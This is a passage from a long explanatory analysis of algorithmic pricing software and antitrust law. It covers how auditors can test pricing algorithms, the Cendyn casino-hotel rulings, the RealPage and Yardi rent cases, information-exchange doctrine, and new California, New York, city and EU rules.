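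Auditors can also use the code to settle disputes about which data the software uses. Harrington quotes a 2023 complaint, *Duffy v. Yardi*, alleging that landlords gave confidential data to Yardi's RENTmaximizer, knowing that the software would use it to calculate their competitors' rents. The code and database queries should show whether the software did this, but evidence of what the landlords knew has to come from contracts, emails and testimony.

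Pricing software with a harmless objective can still set prices above the competitive level. If clients' rents rose together in the training data, the software can underestimate how sensitive renters are to price, as it would if trained on the two hotels' records. The reviewer has to examine the training data to find this problem.

Learning software is harder still to audit. Hartline points out that the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment reached high prices although nothing in their code showed an intention to collude. A neural network's code is even less informative, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

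With a test copy, the auditor can combine code review with the idea of regret. If the software predicts demand for a property at each price, the auditor can use those predictions to find the price that would earn the property the most and compare it with the recommendation. Suppose the software predicts that a hotel would earn $200 more a night at $45 but recommends $50. Something other than that hotel's immediate profit must explain the difference, and the auditor can look for it in the code. This takes far less data than the full regret test, but it relies on the vendor's own estimate of demand, which may be wrong in the way just described.

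Design documents can help an auditor work out why a rule exists. A price floor might be there to protect a client from forecast errors or to stop competitors from undercutting one another, and the code would look the same either way. Notes from the meeting where the vendor chose the floor, and records of the alternatives it tested, could show which purpose the vendor intended.

### How an audit can miss the problem

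Retraining may replace a model within months of a test, so the auditor should record which version produced each result and repeat the main tests after every significant change.

The regret audit has a related limit because it evaluates only one run of the software. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive algorithm. If the coin picks the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They argue that no test using market data alone could do better. An auditor who has the code could examine both branches, and should do so.

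Continuous monitoring is another response. The 2025 paper describes a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to add a second program, called a "pricing wrapper", to each algorithm to keep the combined software's regret low.

**Staged test data.** Software can behave better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Hartline and colleagues (2024) make this comparison and add that pricing algorithms take so many inputs that nobody could test more than a small fraction of the combinations. A vendor that supplies the test data could leave out tight markets, or cities where most competitors are its clients. The auditor should choose the test cases from the live logs without telling the vendor in advance which ones.

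If manual settings are undocumented, a test copy with default settings may be quite different from what clients use. RealPage's market seasonality setting could be switched on or off, and RealPage staff could change a property's peers. The best check is to run the copy on the inputs from thousands of real recommendations and see whether it returns the same prices. If the logged price is $2,060 and the copy returns $1,990, the auditor is missing a setting or an input, or someone changed the result manually.

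**Trade secrets.** Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping their code from competitors, some of which may be in the same lawsuit. A court can limit the review to a few outside experts and forbid them to publish what they find. This protects the vendor but prevents other researchers from repeating the audit. The regret test partly avoids the problem because it needs only prices, sales and the probability of each price. Harrington's audit doesn't need the code if the vendor runs the tests under supervision, but the auditor still has to verify that the vendor is testing the version its clients use.

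## Proving in a US court that competitors agreed

An audit can show what pricing software does, but to win a price-fixing case in a US court, a plaintiff also has to prove that competitors had an agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

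US courts use two standards to decide whether an agreement unreasonably restrains trade. Under the per se rule, some agreements are unlawful without proof of harm to competition, and price-fixing among competitors is the standard example. Under the rule of reason, the court studies the market and weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. If ten hotels agree to charge whatever a vendor recommends, the per se rule applies. Guests who sue don't have to show that competition suffered, but they must prove their own losses to collect damages.

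A hotel's licence with a software company isn't a price-fixing agreement between competitors, because the two don't compete for guests. If ten hotels each license the software, they have ten separate contracts with the company, so the plaintiff also has to prove an agreement among the hotels themselves (the "rim").

### Parallel conduct and plus factors

Direct evidence that competitors agreed, such as an email in which one hotel promises another to follow the software, is rare. Courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence instead, usually starting with parallel conduct. Parallel conduct alone isn't enough, because competitors often do the same thing for the same reason without consulting each other. The plaintiff also needs plus factors, which are additional facts that help a court infer an agreement.

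The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, recognises at least three types of plus factor in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026): a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

Evidence that firms had a motive to conspire or appeared to act against their own interests proves little in a market with few sellers, because both are also present in tacit collusion, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't forbid. Evidence that the firms communicated or adopted a common plan is therefore more useful.

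How much a plaintiff must show depends on the stage of the case. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes its factual allegations are true and decides whether they make an agreement plausible. Plaintiffs usually have to get past this stage before they can demand the vendor's code and emails. Later, to get to trial, they need evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

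### The Las Vegas case

Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Strip, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island. They claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to license Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The district court found too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests abandoned their appeal on that claim. They continued with another claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised room prices.

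The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that claim in August 2025. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) explained that each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to provide software. The licence didn't set room prices or stop the hotel from using another vendor.

Bea also thought that hotels buying advice from the same company still had an incentive to compete. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging for late checkout, but each still wants the others' guests. A ban on sharing a supplier could even weaken competition by forcing some hotels to use a worse one.

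The guests argued that the court should at least have weighed the licences under the rule of reason. Bea answered that this test applies only when there is a restraint on competition. Otherwise, a hotel that hired a painter for its dining room might have to defend its room prices in court. Considering the licences together didn't help the guests, since none of them restrained competition between hotels.

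The ruling doesn't make shared pricing software lawful in general. In footnotes, Bea wrote that the analysis might change if plaintiffs alleged that Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with others. He added that the freedom to reject a recommendation wouldn't protect hotels that had agreed to follow it. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices.

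The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025), and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026 (Perlman, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*, 2026). Declining review doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

### The Atlantic City case

Guests in Atlantic City sued over the same software but kept the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. The defendants include the companies behind Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, Borgata and Hard Rock. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, mainly because the hotels had signed up over a 14-year period, they could still set their own prices, and the guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

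The Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026. It found that the guests did allege pooling, because they wrote in their complaint that the algorithm processes each hotel's nonpublic prices and occupancy along with the same kind of data from its competitors. The district judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm did this. The appeals judges replied that outsiders can't explain proprietary software before they have had a chance to examine it.

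That seems right as a rule about complaints, but it means a vendor that keeps its clients' data separate could spend years in court because a plaintiff alleged otherwise. One remedy would be to examine the data flows early, before the parties spend money on everything else.

**Parallel conduct.** The hotels said that decisions made over 14 years could hardly be parallel. The Third Circuit answered that what mattered was how the hotels behaved once they were all using the software, not when each had bought it. The guests allege that all of them were using it by June 2018, and that prices then rose while occupancy fell:

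- Between 2017 and 2019, the defendants' combined occupancy fell by 8% and their room revenue rose by about 22%.
- By 2019, average room rates had risen by between $15 and $60 a night.
- In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, doesn't fit the pattern. Its prices had no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. If the combined revenue includes Hard Rock, some of the increase came from the new hotel's rooms.

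In Harrington's model of a cartel, prices rise most when the last competitors join, so a late jump in prices isn't evidence against an agreement.

The plus factors the guests allege include a motive to conspire, because the hotels had struggled financially for years after the 2008 recession. The market was also concentrated and difficult to enter. As evidence of a common plan, the guests point to the data exchange, meetings at industry events and the hotels' sudden break from their longtime practice of offering cheap rooms to attract gamblers. A Cendyn executive had also urged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom", much as RealPage did with landlords.

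**Acceptance and overrides.** The guests allege that the hotels accepted 90% of Cendyn's recommendations. They also say an override required special permission, was meant only for "need and extreme circumstances", and counted in a score Cendyn kept for each hotel. The Third Circuit held that the hotels' power to override didn't defeat the claim, because an agreement to fix prices is unlawful even if its members sometimes depart from it. But it added that a claim might well fail if the hotels routinely departed from the recommendations. This could hurt plaintiffs in cases like RealPage's, where fewer than half of final rents were within 1% of the recommendation.

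### Would a casino-hotel ever choose emptier rooms?

The Third Circuit gave particular weight to the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has more reason than an ordinary hotel to cut prices when rooms are empty, because its guests may also gamble. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for hotels that kept their prices up.

The two hotels from the earlier examples, which each sell 100 − 2p + P rooms, show why the argument is attractive. Suppose each guest also brings in $20 of gambling profit. The competitive room price falls from $33.30 to $20, and the cartel price falls from $50 to $40. At the cartel price, a hotel could earn an extra $450 a night by undercutting its rival, compared with about $312 without a casino, so a casino-hotel gives up more by keeping its price high.

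If gambling profit now falls to $10 a guest, the competitive price rises to $26.70, each hotel rents 8% fewer rooms, and room revenue rises by 22%. The guests allege these same changes for 2017 to 2019, but in this example they happen without any agreement. The exact match is a coincidence, but the direction of the changes is expected, because a hotel has less reason to offer guests cheap rooms when they gamble less.

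This may not be what happened in Atlantic City. The opinion cites state reports showing that casino revenue fell from about 72% of the industry's total in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. But those shares don't show how much profit each guest brought in, and a change in accounting could also shift them. The hotels' internal records should show how much they expected an extra guest to spend. For now, the guests' explanation only has to be plausible, even if there are other explanations.

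### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with Cendyn together raised prices | The hotels agreed with one another to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Hotels gave Cendyn nonpublic data | Alleged | Alleged |
| Cendyn used that data to price rivals' rooms | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, also attributed to Cendyn |
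| Overrides | Required permission | Required permission, with discouraging instructions and a score |
| When hotels adopted the software | From 2004 to about 2014 | From 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissed | Revived |

Lawyers disagree about whether these rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a split between the courts in nearly identical cases. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the rulings can largely be reconciled because the plaintiffs made different claims and alleged different facts. Paul, Weiss's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) likewise notes that only the Atlantic City appeal directly addressed a hub-and-spoke claim.

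The second view is more convincing. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas guests had alleged enough to suggest a rim, because the guests had dropped that claim. Its footnote about shared information also leaves room for a complaint like the one from Atlantic City. But Arnold & Porter overstates the difference in how closely the hotels followed the software. Both sets of guests alleged 90% acceptance and restricted overrides, so those allegations can't explain much of the difference in outcome. On this point, the Atlantic City guests added only the scores and the instructions about extreme circumstances.

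The courts seem to disagree about what high prices and empty rooms suggest. The Las Vegas guests also complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill every room and begun to maximise profit. Bea regarded this as normal business behaviour, while the Third Circuit treated similar behaviour as a sign of collusion. The disagreement could matter if a western court gets a complaint that alleges both an agreement among competitors and pooled data.

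Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts. Claims tend to survive if the plaintiffs allege that the vendor pooled competitors' sensitive data and used it to recommend prices, and to fail otherwise. This pattern is a useful guide to how judges treat complaints, but it doesn't mean that pooled data proves an agreement.

The Supreme Court might still take up the question. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, expect the Atlantic City defendants to ask for its review. The justices might want to hear the case because two courts reached opposite results over the same software and the Department of Justice has supported plaintiffs in such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. They might prefer to wait because the case has no factual record yet and more appeals courts may soon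 rule.

As of early December 2026, there was no known request for rehearing or Supreme Court review. The usual 90-day deadline to petition the Supreme Court passed on 27 October, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and a timely request for rehearing would have restarted the 90-day period.

### What sharing data with a vendor proves

Plaintiffs in several cases argue that no firm would give confidential data to a vendor that also serves its rivals unless it knew the rivals were doing the same. If so, sharing the data is against the firm's own interest, and therefore a plus factor. The Third Circuit partly accepted this argument, saying that firms have good reasons to use pricing software but rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of sensitive data in the way the plaintiffs in that case describe.

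Harrington replies that better pricing is reason enough. The dates in the Las Vegas case support him. Caesars began using the software in 2004 and Wynn in 2008. As far as the complaint shows, Caesars gave the vendor its data for several years before any of the rival defendants did, so it can't have been relying on them to do the same.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Harrington's reply easily explains why a hotel lets a vendor use its records to price the hotel's own rooms, but it explains less well why the hotel lets the vendor use them to price a rival's rooms. The hotel might accept this because the vendor offers no other terms, or because it benefits from its rivals' data in return. Neither reason requires an agreement on prices, though a hotel that expects its rivals' data in return is close to agreeing to exchange data.

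This distinction affects how much the evidence should change an investigator's mind. Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the hotels agreed.

- If 90% of colluding hotels and 80% of competing hotels would give a vendor their own data, then learning that these hotels did so raises the chance only to 22%.
- If 90% of colluding hotels but only 30% of competing hotels would let the vendor use that data for rivals, learning that they allowed this raises the chance to 43%.

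The percentages are invented, and courts don't calculate guilt this way. But a plus factor is weaker evidence of an agreement when innocent firms commonly do the same thing.

Contracts can help show which explanation is right. If every client signed the same form and nobody could change it, the form is weak evidence of what the clients wanted. AvalonBay's contract for LRO suggests that some clients could easily refuse to pool their data. If clients had that choice and nearly all the competitors in a city still allowed pooling, it is harder to believe that they chose independently.

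What the hotels knew also matters. The Atlantic City guests allege that each hotel knew its recommendations relied on everyone's data, and knew that the others understood this too. They also allege that Cendyn told the hotels the software would produce much higher prices if they all adopted it than they could get separately. Documents proving this would make the case more like Hasbro's, in which each retailer joined because it was assured the other would. So far these are only allegations, and the Third Circuit noted that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage.

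### The best case for and against inferring an agreement

The organisations that filed friend-of-the-court briefs in both Cendyn appeals included the American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests, and the International Center for Law and Economics, which supported the hotels.

The American Antitrust Institute stressed that the hotels had knowingly given sensitive information to an algorithm and then accepted nearly all its recommendations. The Third Circuit drew on the institute's brief in saying that software can solve the practical problems of running a cartel while avoiding the usual methods of detection. Members of older cartels had to meet, agree on prices and check on one another, which left evidence, whereas hotels that share software only have to send their data and accept a price. If courts required evidence of meetings, the best-organised schemes would be the hardest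 to challenge.

The court also credited the Institute's explanation of the 14-year gap. Hotels that bought an ordinary forecasting tool in 2004 could have begun colluding years later through a more capable version. That is a good reason not to dismiss a case because of adoption dates. But innocent hotels also send data, accept prices and never meet to discuss doing so, so the lack of the usual evidence can't itself count as evidence of an agreement.

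In a brief that the Third Circuit quotes, the International Center for Law and Economics asked where liability would stop. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formula in Excel, manufacturers by using the same forecasting software, or retailers by using the same market research firm's price surveys. If a popular product, high acceptance and rising prices were enough for liability, then the better the software worked, the more likely its users would be to face a lawsuit. Many would presumably settle to avoid legal costs, or buy worse software.

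The Third Circuit answered that these examples leave out what the guests allege, especially the exchange of nonpublic data. This answer works well for the spreadsheet and the forecasting software, which don't need any competitor's data. It works less well for the survey, because a survey firm may also collect private prices from competitors and give all of them something useful in return. The survey would have to differ in details such as how recent the data are, whether the firm recommends a price, and whether its clients have committed to following it.

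The court ended with a comparison by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She imagined a man named Bob who collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tells them all what to charge. If Bob can't lawfully do this, an algorithm probably can't either. The comparison is useful because it makes the technology less mysterious, but it mostly describes Bob's role as the hub. A court would still need to know whether his clients had agreed to follow his advice, or whether each had hired him separately and decided independently to follow it.

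### Other private cases

Courts have also disagreed about which standard to apply to apartment-pricing software. In the renters' class action against RealPage, a federal judge in Tennessee let the main claims proceed in 2023, but under the rule of reason. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a 2024 case about a competing product, a federal judge in Washington State allowed a per se claim, as Arnold & Porter notes. The RealPage renters would therefore have had to prove both an agreement and harm to competition, while the renters suing Yardi could try to prove only an agreement.

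The RealPage case ended in settlements without establishing whether competitors had agreed. The court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented at properties licensed to use LRO, YieldStar or AIRM between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing and have agreed to change some of their business practices.

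The settlement equals about three and a half months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for all US apartments that use pricing software. A settlement also reflects the risk of losing at trial, so its size doesn't show that their estimate is too high.

Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords, but not damages on behalf of residents covered by the private settlements. A judge later refused to let the states join settlement negotiations but said he would consider their objections, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

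The hotel cases have been less successful overall. A federal court in Illinois dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, a case against a travel technology company, on 31 March 2026. The Third Circuit ruled four months later, so the Illinois judge couldn't consider its reasoning.

Plaintiffs are now trying similar claims in other industries. According to Claims Journal's *Wendy's Hit With US Class Action Over Menu Pricing* (2026), a customer sued the restaurant chain Wendy's and its software provider NCR Voyix in November 2026, alleging that they had conspired to inflate prices. Wendy's and NCR Voyix don't compete with each other, so to prove ordinary price-fixing, the customer would need to identify competitors that agreed, as hotel guests and renters must.

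### Facts, inferences and innocent explanations

None of the facts below proves an agreement on its own, and some overlap. For example, high acceptance and parallel prices may both follow from the same decision to trust the software, so an investigator shouldn't count them as independent signs.

| Fact | Inference it supports | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors license the same software | They chose a common way to set prices | It is the best or best-known product |
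| They adopt it within a few weeks of one another | They coordinated the decision | A new version came out, or the vendor ran a sales campaign |
| They give the vendor nonpublic data | Each expected its rivals to do the same | The software needs a client's own records to price its rooms |
| The vendor uses that data to price rivals' rooms | The clients agreed to exchange information, which could support a price-fixing scheme | The vendor's standard contract allowed it, and clients didn't object |
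| Each client knows that its rivals also share data and follow the recommendations | They have a common plan | The vendor advertises its client list and acceptance rate |
| Clients accept 90% of recommendations | They have committed to the vendor's prices | The recommendations are profitable, or checking them takes too long |
| Overrides need permission and affect a score | The vendor is policing the agreement | Managers want to prevent mistakes by junior staff and measure the software's accuracy |
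| Prices rise while occupancy falls | Competitors have stopped undercutting one another | Costs have risen, or an extra guest has become less valuable |
| Sellers in a concentrated market have suffered years of losses | They had a motive to conspire | They each had a reason to look for better pricing software |
| The vendor urges clients to avoid price wars | It is inviting them to coordinate | It is advising each client not to cut prices further than demand requires |
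| Competitors attend the same events | They had an opportunity to agree | Trade conferences attract most of the industry |
| Long-standing pricing practices change suddenly | A new agreement has replaced competition | New managers or better forecasts have exposed an old mistake |
| One competitor assures another, directly or through the vendor, that it will follow the recommendations | They agreed to fix prices | There may be none, unless the message was misreported or the recipient rejected it |

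## Challenging the exchange of data or the software itself

A plaintiff who can't prove that competitors agreed on prices may still prove that they agreed to pool their data. US law treats such an agreement as a separate violation if it harms competition. Some newer state and city laws restrict the pricing software itself. European Union law covers looser forms of cooperation than US law does.

### When exchanging information is unlawful

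An information-exchange claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act still requires an agreement, but the agreement need only be to exchange information. The court then applies the rule of reason, so the plaintiff must show that the exchange harmed competition or was likely to. The Department of Justice made such claims against RealPage and Agri Stats. The Federal Register published the proposed Agri Stats settlement in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026).

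*Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001) explains what courts look for. An Exxon employee sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies, alleging that they had held down the pay of managers, professionals and technical staff by exchanging salary data. A district judge dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice.

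The table applies the court's factors to a vendor that gives each client a recommended price and never shows it another client's data.

| Factor | What the Exxon employee alleged | How it applies to a pricing vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The companies had 80–90% of the market | The share of local competitors that supply data matters, even if some don't use the recommendations |
| Comparable products | The companies matched jobs to 155 benchmark positions and adjusted for differences | The software may do the matching, as RealPage's did with similar floor plans |
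| Ability to wait | Workers can't store their labour and sell it later | A guest needs a room on a particular night, and a tenant needs a home when the lease ends |
| Age of the data | They exchanged current salaries and future budgets | Last night's bookings are more worrying than last year's |
| Detail | Some averages covered as few as three competitors | Clients see no rival's data, but the algorithm may use every booking or lease |
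| Public access | Employees couldn't see the data | Guests and tenants can't see it either |
| Meetings | The companies met at least three times a year to discuss salaries | Some vendors hold user meetings, but software doesn't need them |

Clients' inability to see one another's data matters most when judging how detailed the exchanged data are. Courts view exchanges of averages more favorably than exchanges of individual transactions because a cartel's members can use individual prices to catch cheats. Clients who receive only a recommendation can't do this, but the vendor can. The algorithm can also use a rival's bookings to set a client's price without showing them to anyone. An investigator should therefore consider the detail of the data entering the algorithm as well as its output.

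A recommendation can also reveal information about rivals. Suppose a hotel's own bookings haven't changed since yesterday, but its recommended price has jumped from $150 to $180. The manager can guess that other hotels are filling up, and if only one other hotel shares its data, the manager knows which one. The recommendation can't reveal this if the software uses only the hotel's own current data when it calculates the recommendation.

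The court's reasoning about public access is less convincing for software. Sotomayor wrote that publishing the salary data could have helped employees bargain, which is plausible. But public data can also align competitors' offers, as with the Australian batteries, if the competitors share software that responds to the data faster than buyers can.

The Exxon case also shows why rising pay or falling rents don't rule out harm. Exxon's salaries rose every year, but according to the complaint, its lead over competitors fell from 10.7% in 1987 to 7% in 1993. The employee estimated that the exchange saved Exxon $20 million a year on a salary budget of $800 million. The court decided only that she should have a chance to prove this.

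### The Justice Department's position

In 2023, the Department of Justice withdrew its safe harbour for exchanges of historical, anonymous data that a third party managed. It has since explained its views in several statements of interest, which advise but don't bind courts in other people's lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Statement of Interest States Information Sharing Among Competitors Warrants Closer Scrutiny* (2024) describes one that the department filed more than a year after the withdrawal.

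One case involves MultiPlan, a company that helps health insurers decide how much to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. The insurers argued that they hadn't exchanged sensitive information with each other. The Department of Justice replied in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) that an exchange through an algorithm provider can have the same effects as a direct one, even if the competitors never share their pricing strategies with each other.

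This seems right as economics, but the department relies mainly on *Duffy v. Yardi*, in which the judge considered a vendor that could program its algorithm to maximise prices across an industry. A vendor that did so would be organising a cartel, but it would be harder to challenge one that only used the pooled data to forecast demand.

The Department of Justice also argues that competitors can break the law by agreeing on a formula for starting prices, even if they often charge something else. On that view, rejecting many of RealPage's recommended prices would be a weaker defence for landlords who had agreed to use it, though a plaintiff would still have to prove that agreement.

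The second statement concerns frozen potatoes. Buyers allege that four producers with 97–98% of the market sent weekly sales data to a service called PotatoTrack, which only those four used. Each then received a report comparing its own figures with those of the other three. The producers argued that they had never agreed to exchange anything, and that the reports contained only old, aggregated, anonymous data.

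The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) rejects both arguments as general rules. It relies on *United States v. Container Corp.*, a 1969 Supreme Court case about cardboard box makers who gave competitors their latest prices on request and expected the same in return. The court held that this expectation was enough to show they were acting together. The department adds that exchanging old or aggregated data can still harm competition, so a judge has to study the particular exchange.

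A hotel that sends its records to a pricing vendor gets a recommendation in return, not a report on its rivals. Under the department's reasoning, this could still be a reciprocal exchange if each hotel expected the others' data to improve its own recommendations. A court might disagree if the hotels only wanted good forecasts and didn't care where the vendor got its data. Contracts and sales presentations could show what each hotel expected.

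If there was an exchange, the plaintiff next has to show that it substantially harms competition. Higher prices or fewer occupied rooms would be direct evidence. The plaintiff can instead show that the sellers have market power and that the exchange is likely to harm competition. If the defendants respond that pooling data improves forecasts, the plaintiff can argue that the vendor could get most of that benefit with less harm, or that the harm outweighs the benefit. AvalonBay's contract for LRO, which ruled out pooled data, could help show that a less harmful alternative was practical.

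### California: a broad definition with narrow bans

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology used by two or more persons that "uses competitor data to recommend, align ...". The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) doesn't limit competitor data to nonpublic data, and Alston & Bird (2025) conclude that the term includes public data. The definition also covers wages and commercial terms such as output and level of service.

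Using such an algorithm isn't unlawful in itself. The law bans it in two situations:

- Someone uses or distributes the algorithm as part of a conspiracy or other agreement that illegally restrains trade.
- Someone uses or distributes it and coerces another person to adopt its recommended price or terms.

The first ban adds little to existing law because it applies only to agreements that already violate the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute. The second adds more because it doesn't require an agreement among competitors. Under it, a vendor that coerced a single hotel could be liable, but the hotel would not be.

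The law doesn't define coercion. Asking a manager to explain an override probably doesn't qualify, but threatening to cut off a client that rejects the recommended price might. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor makes this threat while keeping the average price at the competitive level, so the ban could apply even where prices are not raised on average.

Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the California law would have banned algorithms that use nonpublic competitor data, but legislators dropped the ban. Firms can still use their own private software. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an assurance that such tools "remain unaffected".

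AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A plaintiff has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The rule applies to every complaint under the Cartwright Act, including those that don't involve software, but doesn't change what the plaintiff must prove at trial.

California's Assembly Bill 325 applies to all industries. In November 2025 the state's petrol market regulator, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, alerted companies to it in a letter, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

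### New York: a ban on recommending rents

New York's law covers only residential rents but restricts far more software. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software with a "coordinating function", which means that it does all of the following:

1. It collects past or current rents, supply levels, or lease ending and renewal dates from at least two landlords or property managers.
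2. It analyses that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord or manager.

There is an exception for software that applies the rules of rent stabilisation and affordable housing programmes.

A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on such a recommendation. The law treats this as an unlawful agreement, even without proof that the landlord made a deal with a competitor. A separate provision covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by licensing this kind of software. According to *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools*, published by the realtors' association HGAR, private plaintiffs can claim triple damages and attorney's fees.

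The law makes no exception for public data. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues that the law therefore covers software that analyses rents anyone can find online. A landlord could reply that copying rents from a listings site isn't collecting them "from" other landlords, but the law's wording is unclear on this point.

The first step also leaves a large gap, because the data must come from at least two landlords or managers that don't share an owner or manager. A management company could apparently pool data from every building it runs, even if the buildings belong to different owners who compete for tenants. A small landlord who wanted the same amount of data would have to get it from other companies.

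RealPage sued before the law took effect in December 2025, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that RealPage was trying to weaken antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, according to May (2026) in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

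On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision that applies to landlords. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* reports that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which has less protection than other speech. The state so needed only a reasonable fit between the ban and its purpose, but she thought RealPage would probably show that there wasn't one. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found the company only "marginally" likely to succeed.

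The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage opposes the request, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the injunction covers only part of the law. In the meantime, the provision on facilitating agreements may be harder to use. If a landlord's use of the software no longer counts as an unlawful agreement, the state may have to prove that the vendor facilitated an actual unlawful agreement.

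### City bans and federal bills

Several cities acted before New York State did. San Francisco passed the first ban, in 2024. It prohibits software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) lists Philadelphia among the cities with bans, and Minneapolis, Seattle and Jersey City have also passed them. RealPage challenged the ban in Berkeley, California, in April 2025, also on free-speech grounds.

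In Congress, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data or were trained on it, in any industry. The End Rent Fixing Act would apply a three-part test much like New York's to rental housing nationwide. Senators introduced both bills in 2025. Congress hasn't passed either, and they will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

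### European Union law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The EU's Court of Justice defines a concerted practice as coordination in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. For example, one hotel might tell another what it plans to charge next month. The court presumes that the second hotel takes this into account if it stays in the market, unless the hotel proves otherwise. Firms may still watch their rivals' prices and respond to them independently, so tacit collusion alone remains lawful.

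The most relevant ruling is *Eturas* (2016), about an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared. The system's administrator told the agencies in a message that it would cap online discounts at 3%, then changed the software so that an agency had to take extra technical steps to offer more. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the administrator and 30 agencies, although there was no evidence that the agencies had discussed the cap with one another.

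The Court of Justice let agencies that knew about the cap rebut the presumption that they had taken part. Objecting to the administrator could be enough, since an agency might not know who else had received the message. The authority couldn't assume that every agency had read the message just because the administrator had sent it. If other evidence suggested that an agency knew about the cap, the agency could rebut it by showing, for example, that it had never opened that part of the system.

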